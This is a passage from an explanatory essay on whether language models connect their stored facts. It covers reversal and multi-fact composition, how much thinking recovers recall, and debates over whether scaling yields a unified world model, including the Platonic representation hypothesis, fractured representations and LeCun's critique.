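| No extra training | 12.0% | 69.8% | 78.9% | 81.1% |
| 2 and 4 | 4.2% | 24.5% | 59.5% | 74.2% |
| 2, 4 and 6 | 0.0% | 8.5% | 27.9% | 71.9% |
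| 2, 4, 6 and 8 | 0.0% | 7.8% | 20.6% | 36.0% |

Failures fell sharply on questions of the lengths covered in training and much less on longer ones. The model trained on two-fact and four-fact questions improved by 19 points on six-fact questions and by 7 points on eight-fact ones. Fewer than 40 eight-fact questions passed the checks, so chance could easily produce a 7-point change.

The gains at the trained lengths may be inflated. The benchmark contains 120 questions with two or four facts, and the training set for those lengths also contains 120, so the models may have been tested on many of the questions they trained on. If so, the modest improvement at longer lengths is the better measure of what they learned. That improvement resembles the results with invented facts, where models struggled with any kind of combination missing from their training text.

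The first of these training runs took about an hour on one graphics card. A developer could therefore raise a model's composition scores with little compute and without making the model larger, at least on the kinds of question used in training.

### How much thinking recovers

Thinking doesn't change a model's parameters or the facts stored in them, so its effect shows how much the model can get from knowledge it already has. Calderon and colleagues ran WikiProfile, their test of Wikipedia facts, with and without thinking. The first two columns of figures below are percentages of all the facts in the test, and the last is calculated from them.

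| Model | Encoded but not recalled without thinking | Still not recalled with thinking | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 32.5 | 28.9 | 11% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 40.2 | 32.8 | 18% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 40.2 | 31.6 | 21% |
| GPT-4.1 | 29.9 | 19.6 | 34% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31.1 | 18.1 | 42% |
| GPT-5.2 | 35.5 | 17.6 | 50% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 25.9 | 10.9 | 58% |
| GPT-5 | 33.7 | 12.2 | 64% |

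Models trained to think recovered 40–65% of the facts they had encoded but could not recall directly. With thinking, there were only 11–12% of facts that GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro could not recall. These figures slightly overstate the benefit of thinking, because they count facts recalled either with or without it, and thinking sometimes makes a model fail to recall a fact it could otherwise recall.

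Gemma 3 and GPT-4.1 had no such training, so the researchers prompted them to reason step by step. Larger Gemma models recovered a larger share, but even the largest recovered only about a fifth. Thinking made Gemma more likely to answer a question correctly at least once in eight attempts, but less likely to be right nearly every time. Calderon and colleagues suspect that such training makes thinking a dependable aid to recall, though the model families also differ in other ways.

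Written reasoning does little to narrow the gap between models of different sizes. GPT-5 recalled 18 percentage points more of the facts than the smaller GPT-5-mini without it, and 17 points more with it.

Thinking fixed similar shares of GPT-5's failures in both directions, about 73% of the reverse ones (19 of 26 points) and about 70% of the direct ones (12 of 17 points). The gap between directions fell from 9 points to 2 because GPT-5 had more reverse failures to fix. With thinking, Gemini 3 Pro recovered about 73% of its failures on popular facts but only 55% of those on rare ones.

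### Thinking about two facts

Thinking should help with combined questions, because a model can write down the bridge entity and then look up the second fact. Khandelwal and Pavlick compared two models trained to think against models of the same generation that answered directly. The compositionality gap was 18% for OpenAI's o4-mini, compared with 49% for GPT-4o, and 31% for DeepSeek-R1, compared with 41% for DeepSeek-V3.

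OpenAI has not published how it built o4-mini, so the difference could come from its later training, its written reasoning or something else. R1 and V3 are a cleaner comparison because DeepSeek built both on the same pretrained model, but R1 improves on V3 by only 10 points. The test used the same 400 questions as before, only half of them about facts, and limited written reasoning to 2,000 tokens.

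Some gap remains even when a model can write out the steps, perhaps partly because these questions don't state the task, so a model can still fail by guessing the wrong task.

*Composition Collapse* isolates the effect of thinking better by switching it on and off in one model. With up to 16,000 tokens of thinking, Qwen3 corrected 23 of 32 failures on questions with four or more facts. It then failed only 4% of the time when putting events in order, but still failed on 53% of questions about which events came after a given one. The sample is tiny, and the model still wrote a few sentences of reasoning with thinking off.

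### Why thinking helps with a single fact

A question about a single fact has no steps to write down, so it is less clear why thinking should help. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) tested three models that can answer with or without thinking. With up to 100 attempts per question, the models gave correct answers with thinking that they almost never gave without it. The researchers found no sign that complex questions benefited more than simple ones, although their test included few complex ones.

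One reason written reasoning helps is that more tokens allow more computation, as with the filler in Greenblatt's tests of two-fact questions. To test this, the researchers replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's thinking with "Let me think." repeated to the same length. Accuracy rose from 20.6% to 26.2% on one set of questions, compared with 27.9% with the model's own thinking, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on another, compared with 56.9%. A single "Let me think." helped less. On the first set, filler longer than about 2,000 tokens made the answers worse, and no amount of filler matched real thinking.

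The other reason thinking helps is that related facts serve as cues. Without thinking, Gemini 2.5 Flash named the wrong man as the tenth king of Nepal. With thinking, it listed the kings in order and correctly named Birendra. The researchers then turned thinking off and gave the model the facts from its own thinking, leaving out the statement that Birendra was the tenth king. It still answered correctly. When given filler of the same length instead, it named the seventh king. Across the full sets of questions, such lists of facts also helped more than equally long filler.

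This method depends on the model recalling the related facts correctly. On the first set of questions, the final answer was right 41% of the time when every fact in the model's thinking was correct, compared with 26% when at least one was false. Some of this difference arises because the model tends to both state false facts and give wrong answers on hard questions. But a smaller difference remained when the researchers compared attempts at the same question.

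Models also don't retrieve stored facts as well as they could. Ma and Hewitt (2026), in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, found that adding "think step-by-step" to the prompt slightly improved recall in models that already reasoned by default, though it generally did not help with mathematics. They then trained OpenAI's 20-billion-parameter GPT-OSS by rewarding correct answers to trivia questions. Its score on new trivia questions rose from 60.1% to 70.0%, and its scores on three other sets of factual questions rose by 0.6 to 4.2 points. Its reasoning lengthened only from about 94 tokens to 107, and the trained model often reached the right answer sooner instead of reasoning more deeply. Even in a single model, it is therefore hard to separate the effect of better training from that of better reasoning.

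### Working backwards from a name

Thinking can answer a reverse question even if the model has stored the fact in only one direction. Suppose a model can name Tom Cruise's mother when asked, but nothing in its parameters leads from Mary Lee Pfeiffer to her son. Asked which famous actor is her son, it could proceed as follows:

1. It writes a list of famous actors, such as Tom Hanks, Brad Pitt and Tom Cruise.
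2. It recalls the mother of each one. The mothers of Hanks and Pitt have other names, so it rules them out.
3. It recalls that Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer. The name matches the question, so it answers "Tom Cruise".

Every fact here is recalled in the forward direction. Ignoring false matches, the chance of success is

P(right answer) = P(the list includes the right name) × P(the model recalls the forward fact for that name).

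If the list includes the right name 60% of the time and the model then recalls that person's mother correctly 90% of the time, the model will answer 54% of such questions correctly. A longer list is more likely to include the right name, but it takes more text and gives the model more chances to get a mother's name wrong.

The difficulty of a reversed question depends heavily on the clues it contains. One WikiProfile question is which band the bassist Bobby Paterson formed with three former members of Friends Again. Those details narrow the answer to a few Scottish bands of the 1980s, whereas a mother's name alone is little help in identifying her child. GPT-5's 2-point gap may therefore understate how hard reversal remains when a question has fewer clues. Obscure people are also less likely to appear on any list of candidates, which might help explain why thinking recovers fewer of the rare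 facts.

Gekhman and colleagues found that models often list possible answers in their written reasoning. Checking these lists could plausibly explain how the gap between directions closes, but neither they nor Calderon and colleagues tested this.

### Whether thinking counts as integration

Most people can't immediately say which letter comes before Q. They learned the alphabet forwards, so they start a few letters earlier and recite (M, N, O, P, Q). Someone who has practised it backwards can say "P" straight away. Both people know the answer in some sense, but the first has to recite to find it.

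People who count thinking as integration can point out that the answer comes from the model's own knowledge. In WikiProfile, thinking recovered less than 20% of the facts that these models had not encoded, and a much larger share of the facts they had. If integration includes retrieval as well as storage, a model's knowledge of the converse is integrated when the model can reliably reach it by thinking. We also say that people know things they have to work out, and users mainly care whether a model's final answer is right.

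The main objection is that a model makes the connection only when something prompts it to search. A question about Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son would prompt that search, but a request to summarise an article about her gives the model no reason to list actors. Someone who had already made the connection would think of Tom Cruise on reading her name. A model also cannot search for every possible connection in advance, because a million facts form about 500 billion pairs.

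Calderon and colleagues point out that the leading models can access 10–20% of the facts only through thinking, so a model that doesn't always think has to detect when its first answer isn't good enough. They compare thinking to the effort people make when a word is on the tip of their tongue. But people in that state can tell that they know the word, so they keep trying. A model without a comparable signal may give a wrong answer without thinking further.

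Making models think before every answer solves part of this problem, but they are still thinking about the question asked. Longer thinking made almost no difference to the false beliefs that Slocum and colleagues implanted, although the model had probably learned a lot in pretraining that contradicted those beliefs.

A model's conclusions also don't last beyond the conversation. When David Lewis noticed that his three beliefs about Princeton conflicted, he revised them, and they stayed revised. When a model works out who Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son is, its parameters don't change, so it has to work out the answer again in the next conversation. A developer could train the model on what it wrote, but then the training, rather than the reasoning, would have integrated the fact.

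There is a good case for counting thinking as integration when the model is asked a direct question, provided the score is reported as coming from a model with thinking. The objection to counting it is stronger for connections that nobody asks about, which the tests in this section don't measure. A researcher could test for these by asking a model to correct the spelling in an article that describes Tom Cruise and Mary Lee Pfeiffer as strangers, and checking whether it points out that she is his mother.

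## What the trend implies for forecasts of unified world models

Some researchers expect neural networks, including language models, to form a single picture of the world as they grow. Others think larger networks can score better on tests while their knowledge stays fragmented, or that a system trained on text can't form such a picture at all.

### Who forecasts a unified model

The best-known forecast is in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024), which proposes that networks trained on different data for different purposes are "converging to a shared statistical model of reality". The name refers to Plato's cave, where prisoners see only the shadows of real objects. Text and photographs are like those shadows, and the researchers think that larger models trained on more varied data recover more of the world behind them. They describe the endpoint as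 "a unified model that is proficient across various domains and modalities".

*Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) extends the forecast to systems that learn to predict how an environment will change. It hypothesizes that all sufficiently capable models of the same environment will converge on one representation. Its experiments gave this hypothesis some support but also revealed limits that depended on the design of the network.

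To measure convergence, Huh and colleagues used pictures with captions. For each picture, they listed the other pictures that a vision model represented most similarly. They did the same for its caption with a language model, then calculated what share of the two lists matched. Better language models agreed more closely with vision models, but the score reached only 0.16 out of 1. With lists of ten, that would be between one and two matches per picture. The researchers leave open whether the low score reflects strong agreement obscured by noise or weak agreement.

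### Why larger models might converge

Huh and colleagues expect convergence partly because each new task a model must handle rules out some of the internal arrangements that would otherwise work. Larger models can also represent more of the possible solutions, so they are more likely to reach the best one. Finally, training tends to favour simple solutions, and the researchers suggest that this tendency is stronger in larger models.

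A related argument is based on compression. Recording a word that a model gives probability p takes −log₂ p bits, which is 1 bit at a probability of one half and about 10 bits at one in a thousand. A model that predicts text better can therefore record it in fewer bits. Like combining facts, storing a general rule takes less space than memorising each case.

These arguments apply only to tasks that the training text contains. In the theorem about reversal, the simplest solution to the forward questions left out the reverse links. A preference for simplicity won't connect Mary Lee Pfeiffer to her son if the text never requires the model to predict him from her.

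The mathematical part of Huh and colleagues' case concerns a different kind of learner, one that distinguishes things that occur close together from things that don't. The similarity it assigns to a and b approaches

similarity(a, b) = log [P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b))] + constant,

where P(a, b) is the probability that the two occur together. If Tom Cruise and his mother occur together eight times as often as chance would predict, the ratio is 8 whichever of them comes first. This learner can't link him to her without also linking her to him. Next-word training has no such symmetry, so the proof gives no reason to expect language models to overcome the reversal failure.

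The proof also assumes that words and pictures each capture everything about an event. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that real data falls short of this, since no description fully conveys the experience of a total solar eclipse.

### Whether agreement between models shows integration

Convergence between models does not imply integration, which is about how the facts within one model connect. Even if all large models represented the world in exactly the same way, they could still name Tom Cruise's mother and fail to name Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son, because they had all trained on text that puts the celebrity first.

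Convergence could still be indirect evidence of integration if models agreed because only a well-connected solution could do all their tasks. But they might agree because they learned from similar text, and the alignment score can't distinguish these explanations. The score measures only which captions a model represents similarly, so it doesn't show which facts the model can recall from them.

The evidence for convergence is itself in dispute. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, show that common measures of similarity rise with model size even when the models have nothing in common. A model represents each input as a list of numbers, and longer lists produce more chance correlations. For unrelated models with lists of d₁ and d₂ numbers, compared on n inputs, the expected total of the squared correlations is about

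d₁d₂ / (n − 1).

With 1,001 inputs, the total expected by chance is 10 when both lists have 100 numbers and 1,000 when both have 1,000. The usual measures rescale the total, but the chance score still grows with the length of the lists. Depth is also a problem, because researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two 12-layer models give 144 chances of a lucky match, and two 80-layer models give 6,400.

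To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues repeatedly shuffled the data so that pictures no longer went with their own captions, recalculated the scores each time, and counted only similarity above what the shuffled data produced. Most of the apparent convergence in the overall layout of the representations disappeared. The models' representations still matched in which items were close neighbours, but not in how far apart those neighbours were. The overlap in neighbours expected by chance is also low. For lists of k neighbours drawn from n inputs it is k/(n − 1), or 1% for lists of ten drawn from 1,001 inputs, so a score of 0.16 on such a test would be well above chance.

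Models may therefore share many local relations without sharing one overall map. Researchers also disagree about why models share these relations and what that implies. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming but doubts that the models and their capacity alone can explain it. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that models align but sees no good reason to infer a Platonic reality from that alignment, and *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) suggests that some of the alignment may be spurious correlation. Settling what different models have in common wouldn't show whether any one of them can connect its own facts.

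### The same picture from two different networks

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) challenges the assumption that well-organised knowledge develops by itself as models scale. Its main example comes from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures. A small neural network drew each picture by computing each pixel's colour from its position. Visitors chose one or more of 15 pictures as parents of the next generation, and over many generations they bred a network that drew a skull. The researchers then used gradient descent to train another network, with the same layout but random initial parameters, to draw the same skull.

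The two skulls look identical. In the bred network, the left–right symmetry appears in the early layers, and both sides of the face depend on the same parameters. Changing one parameter can open the mouth or make the skull wink. In the trained network, the symmetry appears only in the last layer, and changing any parameter distorts the picture. Kumar and colleagues call this second kind of representation fractured, because it holds one regularity in disconnected pieces, and entangled, because features that should be independent interfere with each other.

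They suspect the order of learning explains the difference. The skull's ancestors were symmetrical long before any of them looked like a face, so the skull inherited its symmetry. But a language model trains on arithmetic and calculus at the same time. It may learn separate arithmetic shortcuts for calculus because it has not yet learned any general arithmetic to reuse.

Kumar and colleagues think GPT-3 was fractured in this way. When asked to add 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers, it correctly answered 9 in all three attempts. When asked to add 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese, it answered 10 in all three. GPT-4 gets both right. They say GPT-4 may have combined its separate ways of adding into one, or may have learned more cases while remaining fractured.

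The skull experiment shows that two networks can behave identically but be organised very differently. It is weak evidence about how language models are organised, because the trained network had to copy only one picture and was not rewarded for learning that skulls are symmetrical. The researchers acknowledge that a network trained on a vast number of skulls might learn the symmetry, but leave that experiment for future work. GPT-3's mistake is also weaker evidence than they suggest, because a single unreliable adding procedure could make more errors with some words than with others.

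They also answer the compression argument. The shortest description of a picture of one skull need not include a separate setting for opening its mouth, so a network could compress the picture well and still be hard to adapt.

### LeCun on language models

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who now chairs the company AMI Labs, thinks language models are the wrong place to look for a model of the world. According to Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026), he told an audience in April 2026 that today's systems "are completely helpless when it comes to the physical world". In his view, a world model predicts how an imagined action would change the current state of the world, and a system could use these predictions to plan. He expects such a model to need images, video, audio and scientific data, not just text.

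In French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE*, LeCun argues that predicting every pixel of a video is futile because most of the details are unpredictable, so a model should predict a more abstract representation instead. He also estimates that all the public text on the internet, about 10¹⁴ bytes, contains no more information than a child's brain receives through vision in four years. LeCun has a commercial interest in this view, since AMI Labs has raised over $1 billion to develop the alternative.

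*From language models to world models*, published by the French data protection authority (CNIL), distinguishes modelling the world from envisaging its possible future states, which is LeCun's aim. Neither is quite the same as having one connected body of knowledge. A robot might predict that a pushed glass will fall but know nothing about Tom Cruise's family, and a system with a perfectly connected encyclopaedia might be unable to predict where the glass's pieces will land. Tests of reversal and composition therefore provide little evidence about whether LeCun is right. His objection matters most to forecasts, like Huh and colleagues', that one model will cover the physical world as well as what people write about it.

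### Unity outside the parameters

A system could also have unified knowledge even if the knowledge in its language model's parameters remained fragmented. Suppose an assistant keeps a file on the Cruise family and reads it before answering any question about them. Correcting the file would correct every answer that relies on it, whether the question asks for the parent or the child and however it is worded.

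Some evidence supports this. A small model that looked up Wikipedia passages answered more consistently across different wordings than a Llama model about 200 times its size. Thinking before answering also lets models recover many facts that they can't recall directly. OpenAI's o4-mini had a much smaller compositionality gap than GPT-4o, though Khandelwal and Pavlick note that both models can use external tools, which makes the improvement harder to explain.

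A shared file helps only if the assistant consults it, and the model's parameters still affect what it looks up and how it interprets what it finds. The files may also contradict each other. Kumar and colleagues point out that people can reorganise what they already know, as when someone realises that two maps show the same place, and that language models have no clear equivalent. An assistant that regularly compared its files and corrected contradictions would come closer to this, although the corrections would be in the files, not the parameters.

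### From the trend to the forecast

An argument from the measured trend to a unified world model needs at least these premises:

1. Larger models are better at reversing, combining and rewording the facts they know.
2. They are better because their facts are more connected, not because their training text stated more of the answers.
3. The improvement will continue as developers build larger models.
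4. It will continue until few failures remain.
5. A model with few such failures draws its answers from one connected body of knowledge.

Factual knowledge becomes more integrated with scale on some tests. Larger Gemma 3 models recalled a much greater share of the facts they had encoded, and larger Llama 3 models had a smaller compositionality gap, meaning they failed less often to combine facts they could recall separately. But in the first Llama models, consistency across different wordings of the same query rose slowly with size, and larger versions of GPT-3 were no better at inferring "B is A" after training on invented facts of the form "A is B".

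The evidence for premise 2 is weaker. Llama 3 8B could sometimes combine an invented fact with a real one, but researchers tested only that size, so the result can't show that the ability grows with scale. When researchers screened out likely shortcuts, larger models did only marginally better than smaller ones. Models that learned to reverse facts also seemed to store each fact's two directions separately.

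Premises 3 and 4 require an extrapolation, and the Llama 3 results allow a rough one. The gap fell from 72% to 39% as the number of parameters grew from 1 billion to 405 billion, or about 13 points per tenfold increase. If the gap kept falling at that rate, it would close in a model roughly a thousand times larger, with more than 400 trillion parameters.

Other curves fit the same two endpoints. The table shows the predicted gap if the trend is a straight line, if each tenfold increase removes about 21% of the remaining gap, and if progress has already stopped.

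| Assumed pattern | 4 trillion parameters | 40 trillion | 400 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 26% | 14% | 1% |
| Same proportion each time | 31% | 24% | 19% |
| No further progress | 39% | 39% | 39% |

The straight line does not fit the intermediate models very well. It predicts a fall of nearly 10 points between the 70-billion-parameter and 405-billion-parameter models, but Khandelwal and Pavlick found no improvement. That comparison is too uncertain to rule the line out, though the gains also shrank in OLMo 2. A line through that family's smallest and largest models would reach zero at about 28 trillion parameters, less than a tenth of the Llama 3 figure, so the forecast depends heavily on which family it is based on.

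The trend also depends on the form of the questions. When Khandelwal and Pavlick added an instruction such as "Add 100, multiply by 2", the gap shrank faster with model size, and the 70-billion-parameter Llama came much closer to closing it. The original figures therefore partly measure how well a model can guess the task. Developers also change more than parameter count. If later models improve because of more text, different training or a design that runs the same layers twice, a curve based on parameters will predict too little progress.

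Premise 5 is false as it stands. The trained skull network makes no visible errors, yet it has no single representation of the skull's symmetry. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) explains why ordinary tests would miss this. Two networks can give the same outputs on the usual inputs and still respond differently when someone changes part of the process. The premise would be more plausible if the model also had to pass tests that make such changes, for example by changing all related answers when a researcher edits one fact. Models given surgical edits have failed this test so far, though the editing method may be at fault.

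The measured trend therefore gives some reason to expect fewer failures, but little reason to expect a unified world model. The forecast could still come true for the reasons Huh and colleagues give, which don't depend on these measurements.

### What the gains of 2025 and 2026 show

Leading language models became much more capable during 2025 and 2026. This counts against the claim that fragmented recall prevents high performance. When they answered without thinking, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, both released in 2025, could not recall about a quarter to a third of the facts they had encoded, yet they were among the best models of their time.

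High performance doesn't show that a model's knowledge is unified. A model with weak connections between facts can still answer correctly by reasoning, by looking things up, or by having learned each answer separately.

Some of the recent gains were in the ability to combine facts. Without written reasoning, Gemini 3 Pro correctly answered about twice as many of Greenblatt's two-fact questions as Claude Opus 4, and GPT-6 Astra seems able to combine even more facts. These gains are better evidence of integration than high scores on general exams, although the choice of questions and the use of looping may explain part of them.

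Kumar and colleagues expect fractured knowledge to do the most harm at the frontiers of knowledge, where there is little data to learn from. Original research results from language models would therefore count against the stronger versions of their view, but would not refute it, since a model might find a new result by trying a huge number of approaches rather than by having well-organised knowledge.

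### What each view predicts

The table compares what the four views imply for tests on future models.

| View | What tests should find | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Larger models converge on one model of reality | Without thinking, gaps keep shrinking with size, even on rare facts, and false statements become less common | Gaps that stop shrinking in much larger models trained on more text |
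| Training leaves knowledge fractured | Failures disappear on well-covered subjects but persist on rare and new ones, and changing one fact leaves some of its consequences unchanged | A single change to a stored fact that corrects every answer depending on it and disturbs no others |
| Language models lack a world model | Models trained on text predict the results of physical actions poorly, and models trained on video do better | Text-trained models that reliably predict the results of actions in unfamiliar physical settings |
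| Unity comes from thinking, memory and tools | Gaps close when models have these aids and reopen when they don't | Gaps that close just as much without the aids |

Huh and colleagues themselves predict fewer false statements if future training data is detailed and varied enough. Most of the other entries are inferences from the general arguments. More than one view could be right, since a model might have well-connected knowledge of geography but need its files for everything else.

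One experiment could test three of the views together. Researchers would teach models of several sizes who wrote a set of invented books and, separately, where each author was born. They would then change the author of one book and ask where its author was born and which books the new and old authors each wrote. If larger models gave more right answers without thinking, that would support convergence. If they did so only with thinking or a file of notes, that would support the view that unity comes from outside the parameters. Scattered failures at every size, along with changed answers about unrelated books, would suggest fractured and entangled knowledge.

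### Belief and understanding

A system may not need a unified world model to have beliefs. Interpretationism, a philosophical position, holds that a system has certain beliefs and desires if we can predict its actions well enough by assuming that it has them and is rational. Smolin and Wilder apply part of this idea to language models, without claiming that it is the correct account of belief. They estimated how a model's degree of belief affected its decisions in two subjects, such as kidney disease and the werewolf game, and used that estimate to predict its decisions in a third. The predictions stayed accurate for the most capable models but became much less accurate for weaker ones.

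They also asked whether a belief belongs to the model or only to one conversation with it. For each case, they had two models write several separate pieces of reasoning, then asked for a probability several times after each piece. About half of the variation in a model's answers to the same case depended on which piece of reasoning preceded the answer. Two copies of a model with the same parameters and evidence can therefore give different probabilities that the same player is the werewolf, so it may be more accurate to attribute the belief to the copy than to the model.

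Fragmentation is another reason to specify the conditions under which a model can recall a fact. GPT-4 could name Mary Lee Pfeiffer when asked for Tom Cruise's mother but couldn't name Cruise when asked for her son, so it is misleading to say simply that it knew, or didn't know, how they are related. This matters when judging honesty, because lying involves saying something one believes to be false. A model that names Pfeiffer as Cruise's mother and soon afterwards says it doesn't know who her son is may be failing to recall the fact rather than lying.

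A model could have many predictable beliefs about a subject and still understand little of it. David Lewis had beliefs about Princeton all along, but he understood the town's layout better once he had made them consistent. If a model's unity came from files and tools, any understanding would belong to the whole system, and the model would understand less without them.
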